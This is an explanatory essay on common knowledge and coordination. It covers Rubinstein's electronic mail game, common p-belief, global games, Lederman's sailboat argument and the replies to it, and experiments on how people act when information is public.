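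A single message without confirmation does much better. If Ann texts Bob and his phone can't reply, she is 90% sure he has the text. If it arrives, Bob is certain that Ann knows of the meeting and has texted him. The meeting is then common 0.9-belief, and both can go. Ann's expected payoff is 3.6.

Between these extremes, suppose the phones stop after a fixed number of messages. The person who sends the last permitted message expects no answer, so silence doesn't alarm them.

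| Messages allowed | What Ann needs in order to go | What Bob needs in order to go | Best chance that both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's text** | Nothing more | The text | 90% |
| **Text and reply** | The reply | The text | 81% |
| **Text, reply and receipt** | The reply | The receipt | 73% |
| **No limit** | No number is enough | No number is enough | 0% |

The figures are worked out for this example, but they follow a general pattern. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game*, notes that two players are less likely to act together when more confirmations are available. With more players this can reverse, because they may settle on a plan in which each needs only a few of the available confirmations, so extra ones give the plan more ways to succeed.

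Morris gives an example in which learning more makes two people less able to rely on each other. Suppose an event is almost certain beforehand. If neither person receives further information, both give it that high probability, and it is always common p-belief between them. If they instead receive information in the pattern of the mail game, it is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

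Rubinstein's players can't choose whether to send confirmations, because their computers send them automatically. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, let the players choose whether to send messages, and made messages costly. The new game has several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore all messages. In another, a single message reveals the state, and the players act together whenever it arrives. Morris and Shin call the automatic chain "artificial and foolish", but they add that people often can't choose how information reaches them.

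### Following orders, and minding about the other person

The chain of confirmations fails only for people who decide for themselves after seeing which messages arrived. Suppose instead that the generals will follow their orders whatever happens. Morris and Shin show that if messengers rarely go missing, the best orders are for the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, without waiting for an answer, and for the second to attack if any message arrives. These orders work even though the confirmations never give the generals common p-belief. Morris and Shin expect computers, which normally follow the rules their designers gave them, to coordinate more easily than people with interests of their own.

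Small delays cause the same split. Suppose a message is certain to arrive, but takes either no time or a few seconds, and the generals have no shared clock. Generals under orders can attack within seconds of each other. But if each general loses heavily for every second spent attacking alone, each would want to wait until the other had certainly started. No pair of starting times satisfies them both, so neither ever attacks.

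Caring about the other person's loss also removes the difficulty. In the meeting game, a person who stays at home gets 3 even if the other goes alone. Suppose instead that both get 0 if only one goes, because Ann would feel as bad about leaving Bob there alone as about being left there herself. Staying is now risky too, so Ann does better by going if she thinks the chance that Bob goes is at least 3/7 (about 0.43). If her text goes unanswered, she puts that chance at 0.47, so she goes. Bob can then go whenever he gets the text, and the endless confirmations do no harm.

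It matters that 3/7 is less than one half. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proved that, for any p below one half, a fact that is very likely beforehand is also very likely to be common p-belief, whatever the system of communication. If the chance that the fact is false is d, the chance that it fails to be common p-belief is at most d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), which is 4d when p = 3/7. So if a meeting has a 99% chance of taking place, there is at least a 96% chance that people have common 3/7-belief that it will. The proof assumes that people start from the same probabilities and update them correctly. There is no such guarantee when p is one half or more, as the mail game shows.

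### Private estimates of the payoffs

Ordinary uncertainty about payoffs has the same effect as lost messages. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied what they called global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error.

Suppose that going to the meeting is still worth 4 if both go and 0 alone, but staying at home is worth x to each of them, where x depends on how good tonight's television is. Whatever the other does, going is better if x is below 0 and staying is better if x is above 4. If x is between 0 and 4 and is common knowledge, it is an equilibrium for both to go and also for both to stay. But Ann and Bob each have only a private estimate of x, with a small error that is as likely to be upwards as downwards. Before making their estimates, they have no reason to favour any value of x over others close to it.

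Let h be the highest estimate at which either of them would ever go. It can't be much above 4, because nobody goes when staying is worth more than that. Suppose Ann's estimate is exactly h. Bob's is about as likely to be above hers as below it, and if it is above, he stays. So she thinks there is at most a one-half chance that he goes, which makes going worth at most 2 to her. Staying is worth about h, so she would go only if h were 2 or less. Therefore nobody goes on an estimate above 2.

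The same argument works from the other end, starting with the lowest estimate at which either person would ever stay. Both go on any lower estimate, so a person with exactly that estimate thinks the other is at least 50% likely to go. Going is then worth at least 2, so staying can be better only if the estimate is 2 or more. Together, the two arguments show that each person goes if their estimate is below 2 and stays if it is above 2.

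In the original meeting game, staying home is worth 3, so Ann and Bob would stay home even if their errors were tiny and both could see that going together was better. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in any game with two players and two choices each, as the errors shrink to zero, the players end up at the equilibrium that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium where both players make the choice that is best against someone equally likely to do either thing.

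These private errors work like the gauges at the river. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1 and Ann's is 3.0, she knows that x is at most 3.1. But Bob's estimate might be as high as 3.2, so for all she knows he thinks x could be 3.3. By the same reasoning, he might think that she allows for 3.5, and so on through 3.7 and 3.9 to 4.1, where going together would no longer be worthwhile. Their mutual knowledge that they would both gain by going therefore holds for several orders and then fails. The doubt is too probable to ignore, because each step is about as likely as not.

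Morris and Shin applied the argument to currencies in 1998. Speculators profit from selling a currency only if enough others sell to force a devaluation. If they all knew exactly how strong the economy was, and this was common knowledge, either attacking or not attacking could be an equilibrium over a wide range of conditions. If their private information differs slightly, they attack only when the economy's strength is below a single level.

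Public information can bring the other equilibria back. If a trusted announcer tells everyone the exact value of x, it is common knowledge again, and the private estimates no longer matter. An inexact announcement can be enough. Suppose that a public forecast puts x at 2, and that the forecast and the private estimates all have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. If Ann's own estimate is 3, she will average it with the forecast and expect x to be 2.5, so Bob's estimate is probably lower than hers. If their plan is to go whenever their estimate is below 3, she is about 79% sure that he will go. Going is then worth 3.2 to her and staying only 2.5, so she prefers to go too.

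Now suppose that Ann's estimate is 1 and the plan is to go only on estimates below 1. She settles on 1.5 and thinks Bob's estimate is probably higher than hers, so she gives him only a 21% chance of going and stays at home. Because of the forecast, she no longer thinks his estimate is equally likely to be above or below hers, as the argument for a single outcome required. Either a generous plan or a cautious one can therefore hold if both people expect it to be followed. If the private estimates are accurate enough compared with the forecast, the odds are nearly even again and there is only one outcome.

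### Too many places to meet

Monderer and Samet's result assumes a limited number of choices. Morris and Shin give an example without that limit. Two people want to meet somewhere on a street with an open-air bar at one end (point 0) and an indoor restaurant at the other (point 1). They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability e, so the weather is common (1 − e)-belief.

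Their payoffs fall with the square of the distance between them, so each does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be. The local person allows for a wrong forecast by standing slightly towards the restaurant in dry weather and slightly towards the bar in wet weather. The distance between these two spots is 1 − 2e times the distance between the visitor's two spots. The visitor makes the same allowance, so the visitor's distance is also 1 − 2e times the local person's. With e = 0.05, each distance must equal 0.81 times itself, so it must be zero. They can still agree on a spot, but they have to use the same one in all weather.

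If they could stand only at the two ends of the street, they could use the weather to choose between them. Each would go to the end that the other was 95% likely to choose, because the only alternative would be the opposite end. When they can stand anywhere, every small doubt leads to a small adjustment, and the adjustments build on one another until the information is useless. Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson proved that any convention in which people choose from a continuous range can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they happen.

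### Enough people instead of everyone

Common p-belief still depends on every member of the group, and in a large group someone will almost always have missed the news. Burrell and Schoenebeck relax this requirement with "factional belief", in which at least a given share of the group believes the fact with probability at least p, at least that share believes with probability at least p that this is so, and so on without end.

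Suppose ten friends each see the "Fred liked this" label independently with the same known probability. Going is worth 4 if enough of the ten go and 0 otherwise, and staying is worth 3. Everyone who sees the label plans to go.

| How many of the ten must go | Smallest probability at which going is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| **10** | 0.97 |
| **8** | 0.81 |
| **5** | 0.51 |
| **3** | 0.28 |

If all ten have to come, even a probability of 0.95 is too low, because the chance that the other nine have all seen the label is only 0.63. If only three have to come, a probability of 0.3 is high enough, though it was too low for Ann and Bob as a pair. These figures, too, are specific to this example.

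In Burrell and Schoenebeck's example, people decide whether to revolt. They live on a large grid whose opposite edges join, so everyone has exactly four neighbours. Some people support the government and will never revolt. The others will revolt if they think there is at least a 2/5 chance that half the population will. The country is equally likely to be in a rebellious state, in which each person has a 4/5 chance of being willing to revolt, or a loyal one, in which that chance is 1/5. People see only their own attitude and those of their four neighbours.

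Each person therefore has a sample of five. The country is in the rebellious state with probability 4/5 if three of the five are willing, and 1/5 if only two are. A willing person with at least two willing neighbours is at least 80% sure of the rebellious state. Burrell and Schoenebeck call such people candidates. In the rebellious state, about 78% of the population are candidates on average.

Using a deliberately crude bound, Burrell and Schoenebeck show that in the rebellious state, the probability that at least half of the population are candidates is 0.56 or more. Multiplying this by 4/5 shows that each candidate assigns a probability of at least 0.44 to at least half of the population being candidates, which is above the 2/5 that candidates require. So whenever half the population are candidates, at least half the population are sure enough of this, and a revolt by all the candidates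 is an equilibrium. In a large population the true probability is higher than the bound, because the share of candidates is almost certain to be close to its average.

Each person on the grid sees at most four others, and only the way the grid works is common knowledge. If people insisted on certainty, as they do in Chwe's model of networks, the largest groups able to act would be pairs of neighbours. The revolt is possible but not certain, because if all the willing people expect nobody to revolt, nobody will. In the loyal state, about 4% of people still have enough willing neighbours to be candidates, and they would revolt and fail.

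Burrell and Schoenebeck also asked how hard it is to work out which revolts a network can support. Sometimes no efficient method can find the exact answer, but finding a close one is feasible for large networks in which nobody has too many links. Their method uses only the number of links each person has, not whom the links connect.

People may manage with much simpler reasoning than this. Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, compare rules of thumb for joining a hunt that needs a certain number of hunters. An "egoist" joins if he has enough willing neighbours, assuming that they all know what he knows. He may turn up alone, since his neighbours may not have heard of one another. Someone more careful assumes that everyone else is an egoist, and joins only if enough neighbours would then join. Liddell and DeDeo say that this one extra step of reasoning is equivalent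 to requiring a big enough group of willing people who are all linked to one another. In their model, that is exactly when the group's willingness is common knowledge.

The careful rule disadvantages people whose neighbours don't know one another. Liddell and DeDeo simulated networks of 100 people, each with about 18 links, and tuned the rules to produce the same average participation. When people simply copied neighbours who had recently hunted, everyone had an almost equal chance to take part. Under the careful rule, the chances were much less equal, and people whose neighbours also knew one another took part most often.

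## Does anyone ever have common knowledge, and does acting together need it?

People may never have common knowledge, and common p-belief is a substitute for it. Halpern and Moses showed that, strictly speaking, tiny differences in when the muddy children take in their father's words prevent common knowledge. Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017) that tiny differences in how things look also prevent it, even when two people are looking at the same large object.

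### The sailboat

Ann and Bob are contestants on a game show, and each has a button. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with a boat they pick at random from a range of sizes. If the new mast is taller than the toy's and both contestants press, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the new mast isn't taller, pays $100. This time the new mast is 300 cm tall.

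Neither contestant could miss that this mast is taller than the toy's, and each can see the other looking. Lederman calls facts like this "public information", meaning that they are out in the open between people. Most theories imply that ideal reasoners, if it is public that they are ideal, have common knowledge of whatever else is public between them. To test this, Lederman supposes that the hosts truthfully announce that Ann and Bob are both ideal reasoners. The hosts also teach the two of them how accurate human eyesight is, so that these premises are public too:

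1. Ann and Bob both draw the logical conclusions that the argument uses.
2. If the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it is that height.
3. If the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other.

The third premise rests on how well people judge sizes. Lederman supposes that when two masts differ in height by 3%, people pick the taller one 80% of the time, which is roughly in line with experiments. That isn't reliable enough for knowledge, just as you don't know that a coin that lands heads 80% of the time will land heads on the next toss. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Ann, she doesn't know that it isn't 291 cm. And if it is 291 cm, it may look exactly 291 cm tall to Bob.

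For all Ann knows, then, the mast looks 291 cm tall to Bob. She also knows that he is in the same position. If it looks 291 cm tall to him, then for all he knows, it looks 282 cm tall to her. So Ann can't rule out that Bob can't rule out that it looks 282 cm tall to her. Each further step lowers the height by another 3%.

| Step | Whose view is in question | How tall the mast might look |
|---|---|---|
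| 1 | Bob's | 291 cm |
| 2 | Ann's | 282 cm |
| 3 | Bob's | 274 cm |
| 10 | Ann's | 221 cm |
| 20 | Ann's | 163 cm |
| 36 | Ann's | 100.2 cm |
| 37 | Bob's | 97.2 cm |

After 37 steps, the mast might look shorter than the toy's. So they don't have mutual knowledge of order 37 that the mast looks taller than 100 cm to both of them. By the second premise, they don't have mutual knowledge of order 38 that the mast *is* taller than 100 cm. The argument doesn't depend on the 3% figure. At 1%, it would take 110 steps.

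The chain works like the one in the river example, with eyes in place of gauges. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had already argued that people don't always know what they know, because knowledge needs a margin for error. But Lederman's argument doesn't require anyone to be unsure of their own mind. Ann may know exactly how the mast looks to her, as long as she is slightly unsure how it looks to Bob.

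### From one mast to everything

Lederman argues that Ann and Bob don't even have common knowledge that the thing on the stage is a boat, by applying the argument to height, width and curvature together. For all Ann knows, the boat looks slightly wider and more distorted to Bob, and a long enough chain of such possibilities ends with a giant piece of canvas hanging from a pole. The argument also applies to announcements, because a chain of small differences in pitch and volume leads from spoken words to animal noises.

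The same steps apply to the people themselves. For all Bob knows, he looks slightly greyer and squatter to Ann than he really is, and enough of these steps lead to a Bob who looks like a rock. So at some order, Ann and Bob lack mutual knowledge that Bob isn't a rock. Rocks know nothing, so at the next order Ann and Bob have no mutual knowledge of anything.

Lederman thinks his arguments remove the main reason for believing that people have common knowledge, and that the hypothesis that they never do is worth exploring. He doesn't claim to have proved this hypothesis. His premises about perception have to be public, and few people have been publicly taught about their own eyesight. The sailboat argument also doesn't rule out mutual knowledge of low orders. Ann and Bob can still have mutual knowledge of order 10 that the mast is taller than the toy's.

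A shorter argument for the same conclusion doesn't rely on the psychology of vision. Whenever something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. If Bob has the slightest doubt about whether Ann was listening to an announcement, the argument goes, he doesn't know that the announcement is common knowledge, so it isn't. People almost always have such doubts.

The short argument is weakest where it infers a lack of knowledge from a slight doubt. By that standard, even individuals would know almost nothing. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, follows the philosopher Richmond Thomason in treating common knowledge like ordinary knowledge, which can survive far-fetched possibilities when circumstances are normal and little is at stake. People can know that they have hands without refuting every sceptic. But the argument does work against common *certainty*. That matters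 because, as Lederman points out, the results that support common p-belief assume common certainty about such things as the payoffs and each player's rationality.

### Replies to the sceptics

One reply to the sailboat argument is to deny its third premise. Sbardolini discusses a version from the philosopher Immerman, who holds that people sometimes know that something looks a certain way and couldn't look any other way. A few isolated exceptions wouldn't be enough, because the argument could avoid them by using slightly smaller steps. Sbardolini himself objects that the reply doesn't answer another sceptical argument. Aumann's theorem rules out common knowledge of a disagreement between people who started from the same probabilities, yet it seems possible for two such people to disagree openly. If so, something can be public between them without being common knowledge. A defender of common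 knowledge could deny that people start from the same probabilities, but that wouldn't answer the sailboat argument.

Sbardolini thinks that only ideally rational people have common knowledge, because they, unlike us, are never ignorant of how things appear to one another. On this view, economists and linguists can keep their models, which describe ideal people and help us understand what collective rationality is. But he accepts that such models don't predict how we behave, so his defence is of little use to anyone who wants to explain why a real crowd marched by appealing to common knowledge.

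Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that Ann and Bob lack the endless list of knowledge, but use Lewis's definition to explain why the mast's height is still public. Ann and Bob both have a clear view of the boat and of each other. This shared setting is the basis that gives each of them reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that the other has such a reason, and so on.

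You can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. Ann can't rule out that the mast is 291 cm tall, but she has no reason to believe that it is. She has reason to believe that if it were 291 cm, Bob would have reason to believe that it was between 282 and 300 cm. She can't conclude from this that Bob has reason to believe it, because she has no reason to believe that the mast is 291 cm. The chain of heights that Ann and Bob can't rule out therefore runs down past 100 cm, while their reasons to believe stay at 300 cm at every level.

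Bozdag and Roy built a formal model to show that these claims are consistent. In it, Ann and Bob each have reason to believe that the mast is exactly 300 cm tall, which a sceptic can challenge. Lederman thinks his premises are at least as plausible for justified belief as for knowledge. If the model gave Ann reason to believe only that the mast was between 291 and 309 cm tall, the range would widen at each level and the chain would start again. Bozdag and Roy also assume that the setting meets Lewis's conditions, and they offer the model only for this case.

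Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, does without the list. In her view, when two people attend to something together, the pair can know it as a single mind, and this knowledge isn't built out of what each knows about the other. She compares this to the way one person combines sight and touch. Someone who looks at two metal bars while feeling them can sometimes tell which is wider when they couldn't by sight alone. Sight doesn't have to represent what touch detects for the two to combine.

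Nagel argues that in conversation, the speaker puts something forward and the listener accepts it with an "oh", an "okay" or a nod. These signals guide the speaker without becoming a topic themselves, so nobody has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. That would explain why people who talk face to face don't end up in an endless exchange of confirmations, as in the electronic mail game.

Lederman doubts that the standard examples of public information have any interesting psychology in common. Nagel thinks he has overlooked live interaction. If you eavesdrop on two people discussing a secret, the secret isn't out in the open among the three of you. If one person presses an object into another's palm under the table, its presence is out in the open between them even though neither can see it.

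The sailboat argument concerns what each person knows about the other, so it doesn't apply to knowledge of this kind. But Ann's choice in the meeting game depends on what she expects Bob to do, so an account of what the pair knows still has to explain how she comes to expect it. Nagel's account also doesn't cover people who see the same label on separate screens, because they aren't interacting.

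### Generals who might be fanatics

Even if people never have common knowledge, they still act together. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), Lederman imagines generals who exchange seventeen messages, never attack, and then have to explain themselves to their queen. He thinks attacking after a few messages could be rational, so something must be wrong with models in which it never is.

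He rejects the claim that rational generals attack only if they commonly believe that they will. To derive that claim, assume that neither general attacks unless he believes the other will, and that a general who attacks believes he is attacking. Assume also that the generals, North and South, commonly believe both of these things. If both attack, North believes that South is attacking. Since North also believes that South attacks only if South believes North will, North believes that South believes that North is attacking. The same reasoning gives every higher level of belief.

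Lederman shows that this proof fails if the generals' belief in each other's rationality stops at some finite order, however high. Suppose they have never met, and each takes seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who would attack regardless, or that the other may take *him* for one. The chain of "he may think that I may think" then ends with a general who would attack without believing that the other will. The general one step earlier can rationally attack because he expects the fanatic to, and the general before that can rely on him in turn.

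Lederman treats the electronic mail game in the same way. In the earlier example, a success was worth 1 and a failure −2. Bob played safe when his screen showed 1, because there was a 0.53 chance that Ann's showed 1 too and he was sure that she would then play safe. Suppose instead he thinks there is a 60% chance that she is reckless enough to take the risk at 1, and that she will take it at 2 whether or not she is reckless. The chance that she takes the risk is then 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.47, or about 0.79. For Bob, taking it is worth 0.79 − 2 × 0.21, or about 0.37, while playing safe is worth 0, so he takes it. By the same calculation, a sensible Ann who thinks she is probably facing this Bob can take the risk when her screen shows 2.

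So neither player has to be reckless, as long as they don't commonly know that both are sensible. Lederman uses rationality as his example, but allows that a different common knowledge assumption in the models may be at fault.

### Sufficient, necessary or helpful?

When people call common knowledge the key to acting together, they may mean that it is enough for a group to act together safely, that a group can't do so without it, or only that it helps.

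Whether common knowledge is enough for people to act together depends on what is commonly known. Common knowledge that Ann and Bob will both go to the meeting is enough, though each would also have reason to go if they simply knew that the other was going. Common knowledge of the background facts isn't enough. Lederman points out that in the sailboat game, it's possible that neither player would press even if the height of the mast, the prizes and both players' rationality were all common knowledge.

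De Freitas and colleagues write that common knowledge is "necessary for coordination", but they also describe coral that coordinate without it. The coral release their eggs and sperm into the sea at the same time because evolution has tied each animal's behaviour to the full moon, and they have no beliefs about one another. De Freitas and colleagues presume that people, who keep finding new things to do together, need to infer what others know. They also count credible beliefs as knowledge, so the condition they call necessary is closer to common p-belief.

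People can also rely on habit and precedent. Pedestrians avoid walking into each other, and diners who pass the soup hold on until their neighbour has it. Lederman thinks that Ann could predict Bob's choice in the sailboat game similarly. In her experience, people who have looked at something together, checked each other's eyes and seen that a joint action would benefit everyone have usually done their part. He compares this to working an unfamiliar door handle, which people can do because they have used other handles. Since Ann stands to win $1,000 or lose $100, pressing is worthwhile as long as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that Bob will press.

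This explanation doesn't settle which past situations people treat as similar, a question Lederman calls a difficult empirical problem. People may have learned to act together specifically after public events, in which case publicness would still explain what they do, even though the endless list would not.

Pinker told Mounk that focal points, the options that stand out to everyone, often solve coordination problems where people don't literally have common knowledge. Schelling suspected that a couple who lost each other in New York might both go to the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. In Pinker's account, each can guess that the clock will occur to the other, and that the other will expect this. That takes a few levels of expectation, which people can manage.

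Where a model does make common knowledge necessary, it is because of a particular assumption.

| Model | Assumption that stops people acting on less | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Halpern and Moses's generals** | The plan must guarantee that neither attacks alone | Three messengers can cut the risk of a lone attack to 1 in 1,000 |
| **Lederman's generals** | They commonly believe that neither attacks without believing that the other will | They can attack after a few messages |
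| **Rubinstein's email players** | They commonly know that both are rational, and every message gets an automatic reply | They can take the risk after a message or two |
| **Chwe's networks** | People join only if they are certain that enough others will | Larger groups can act on good odds |
| **Shin and Williamson's conventions** | People choose from a continuous range | With two choices, people can use information that is only very probably shared |

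Common knowledge usually helps when people want to match each other's choices, because it removes every doubt about what the others know. But common knowledge of rationality can do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which Alan and Fiona take turns, and each can either end the game or pass. If both always pass, each gets 3. On the fourth and last turn, though, Fiona would do better by ending the game. Expecting this, Alan would end it on the third turn, and expecting that, Fiona would end it on the second. Alan therefore ends it on the first turn, and each gets 1. This reasoning requires Alan to know enough about what Fiona knows of his rationality. If he had doubted that she would reason this way, they might both have done better.

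Habit can replace the higher orders of knowledge for Ann and Bob. If both have turned up at every meeting that Fred liked, Ann can be confident that Bob will come if he sees the label. But she still has to judge whether he has seen it, and she should stay at home if she thinks the chance is below 3/4. If they have met every Thursday for years without checking, she doesn't need the label at all.

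## Do people behave differently when something is public?

People take more risks together after a public announcement than after private messages about the same facts. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this with an online game in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. Their four experiments included a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

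### The butcher and the baker

In one experiment, participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher had the matching choice. Hot dogs were worth making only when their price was high, so each player had to consider whether the other knew the day's price. The experimenters varied how players learned it. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the versions from the baker's side, and Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) gives Thomas's figures for how many people chose to work together.

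| How the news arrived | What the baker knew about the butcher | Share who tried joint work |
|---|---|---|
| **Private message** | Nothing | About 15% |
| **Messenger told both** | He knew the price | About 50% |
| **Messenger told both, and told the butcher that the baker would hear** | He knew the price and knew that the baker knew it | About 50% |
| **Loudspeaker** | He had heard the same announcement | About 85% |

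Pinker gave slightly different figures in a 2016 talk: about 10% for private messages, just under half for the messenger and about 90% for the loudspeaker.

The 50% in the second row is hard to explain as careful reasoning. The butcher in that row doesn't know that the baker has heard the price, so he is in the same position as a baker with a private message, and only about 15% of those bakers took the risk. If buns without hot dogs earn nothing, a baker who foresaw this should make buns only if they pay nearly seven times as much as rolls, but about half made them anyway. These bakers may have stopped thinking once they knew that the butcher had heard the news.

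The payoffs also had less effect than they would if people were weighing the odds. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that only about 15% cooperated on private knowledge, even when his team varied the payouts or the number of people. Bolander and colleagues likewise note that attempts to coordinate in this study did not track the payoffs, contrary to standard rational choice theory. Someone who weighs the odds needs more confidence when the safe option pays more, as Ann would in the meeting game if staying at home were worth more. Thomas and his co-authors conclude that people have a distinct mental category for common knowledge, which permits them to take a joint risk. On that view, a loudspeaker announcement leads people to cooperate mainly by giving them common knowledge, rather than by raising their estimate of the odds.

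A much larger set of experiments supports a simpler explanation, that people can better predict what others will do when something is public. *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered studies with 5,580 people. Participants could contribute to a shared benefit that was provided only if contributions reached a minimum. They were more likely to contribute when this minimum was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately. Their estimates of how many others would contribute, and how sure they were, helped explain the effect. But the researchers did not experimentally vary these expectations, so some people may have decided to contribute and then assumed that others would do the same.

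### When publicness holds people back

Common knowledge doesn't always make people more willing to act. De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker review their experiments in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019). Besides the market game, the experiments cover bystanders, innuendo, charity, embarrassment and moral condemnation.

Bystanders face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, in which one helper is enough and everyone would prefer someone else to do it. Suppose that each bystander gains 4 if anyone helps a stranger, and that helping costs the helper 1. Someone who knows that nobody else has noticed should help, because helping yields a net gain of 3 and not helping yields 0. If two people have common knowledge of the emergency, in one equilibrium each helps with a probability of 75%. With five people, each person's probability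 of helping falls to 29%, and the chance that nobody helps rises from 6% to 18%. In Behavioral Scientist, Pinker notes that this reasoning assumes common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues say that the experiments on bystanders, like those on markets, innuendo, charity and embarrassment, found that people made different choices when knowledge was common.

People sometimes choose their words to keep something from becoming common knowledge. Pinker gives the example of a driver stopped for speeding. If the driver openly offers a bribe, a dishonest officer might let him go, but an honest one would charge him with bribery. If he only hints, a dishonest officer can still take the money, while an honest one can't prove what he meant and will probably just write the ticket.

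James Lee and Pinker tested whether hints create common knowledge, using stories about a bribe, a threat and a sexual overture. In one, Michael drives his colleague Lisa home after dinner. In different versions, he remarks on how early it still is, offers to show her his holiday pictures or the view from his balcony, or asks her outright to come over for sex. Participants judged what each of them was thinking, then what each thought the other was thinking, and so on. Participants became less certain with every level when Michael hinted, but stayed certain throughout when he asked outright. A hint can therefore let two people both know what one of them meant without making it common knowledge.

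Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker also had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges on a video screen. The video was a recording, but some singers thought they were seeing judges who didn't know the singers could see them, while others thought the judges knew. Both groups were embarrassed, but the second group was much more so. Both groups thought judges were watching them and differed in what they thought the judges knew, so this is a cleaner comparison than one between a messenger and a loudspeaker.

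Pinker brought this research together in a 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* One review, *The Naked Truth*, criticizes the personal anecdote that follows the singing experiment, but this is an objection to his style and doesn't affect the evidence.

### How many levels do people infer?

These experiments show that people respond to whether something is public, but not that they infer what others know about each other's knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that a public event might directly trigger an urge to coordinate, as the full moon does in coral. In their 2026 paper, they therefore asked people what the characters in a story knew about one another.

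They analysed the answers of 60 people in their first study. Each person read three stories, one for each of three kinds of information. In one story, a car crashes in front of a garden that Edward and Sally share. In the public version, they are there together. In the asymmetrical version, only Edward is in the garden, and Sally's roommate phones to tell her about the crash and that Edward saw it. The reciprocal version is the same, except that the roommate then goes out and tells Edward about the call.

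Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking various things. The simplest was that a crash had happened, and the others were nested two ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), four and six levels deep. For public events, the average rating was 87.7% for the event itself and 76.2%, 74.1% and 72.5% for the nested beliefs, so confidence dropped at the first nested belief and then hardly changed. Participants rated nested beliefs far lower when the story didn't justify them.

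To get closer to an endless list, the researchers wrote a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. They described three commentators who all found the sentence hard to think about. One thought Edward and Sally would know it however many levels it had, one thought they wouldn't, and one thought there was no way to tell. 63.3% of participants agreed with the first commentator after a public event, compared with 23.3% after an asymmetrical one.

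In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons about two security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. In the private version, each guard sees the spill from behind a bookshelf and can't see the other. In the public version, they stand in the open and see each other looking. In two intermediate versions, the guards secretly watch each other or learn from security footage that the other saw them. After the public version, 89.5% judged the 18-level belief justified, compared with 17.5% after the private one.

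People don't need to work through the levels to feel that all of them hold. But they also attributed nested beliefs that nothing justified. In the private cartoon, average ratings for beliefs two, four and six levels deep ranged from 30.2% to 35.5%, when they should have been at the bottom of the scale. The researchers think that people extrapolate from simple knowledge to deeper levels, though they accept that some participants may have avoided the ends of the scale. Careless answers would also raise the average, because a rating that should be at the bottom can only err upwards. De Freitas and Pinker made a similar mistake. They assumed that asymmetrical information justified two levels of belief, until their co-author Yuhui Huang noticed that it didn't. As a result, the researchers never asked about beliefs one level deep, which would have separated the private cartoon from the next one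 up.

Someone who sees "Fred liked this" alone on a screen is in much the same position as a guard behind a bookshelf. Suppose that 17.5% of people who see the label treat Fred's like as common knowledge and go to the meeting, while the rest stay at home. If Ann and Bob have both seen it, they will both go only about 3% of the time, and one of them will go alone about 29% of the time. People who overread the label will therefore usually find that the other person hasn't come. This is only an illustration, because the participants were judging characters in cartoons. Real users may also make the opposite mistake, since Facebook users tend to underestimate their audience.

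### The canteen dilemma

Bolander and colleagues studied the same mistake with money at stake. In their game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must go either to the canteen or to the office. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best by meeting in the canteen for coffee. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

The arrival times form a chain like the river levels. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but their colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to consider that their colleague may arrive at 8:50 and would then have to consider an arrival at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:10 knows that "we both have time" is mutual knowledge of order 4, but it is never common knowledge. The players are certain to end up in the same place only if both always go to the office.

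The main experiment had 680 paid online players, and another 122 students played unpaid in class. Each online player started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it in every round. For players who said they were very certain of their partner's choice, meeting in the canteen cost one cent, both going to the office cost two cents, and making different choices cost $9.21. Two players who always went to the office could have kept $9.80 each. On average, the online players kept $2.36, and more than half lost everything.

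Players noticed the danger only when they arrived close to 9:00. About half went to the canteen at 8:50, and about 90% did at 8:40. Losing money hardly changed these choices. The researchers later asked at what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if both players could agree on a time beforehand. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked whether it was common knowledge at 8:10 that both had arrived before 9:00, 89% said yes, though the researchers acknowledge that some probably meant the phrase in its everyday sense.

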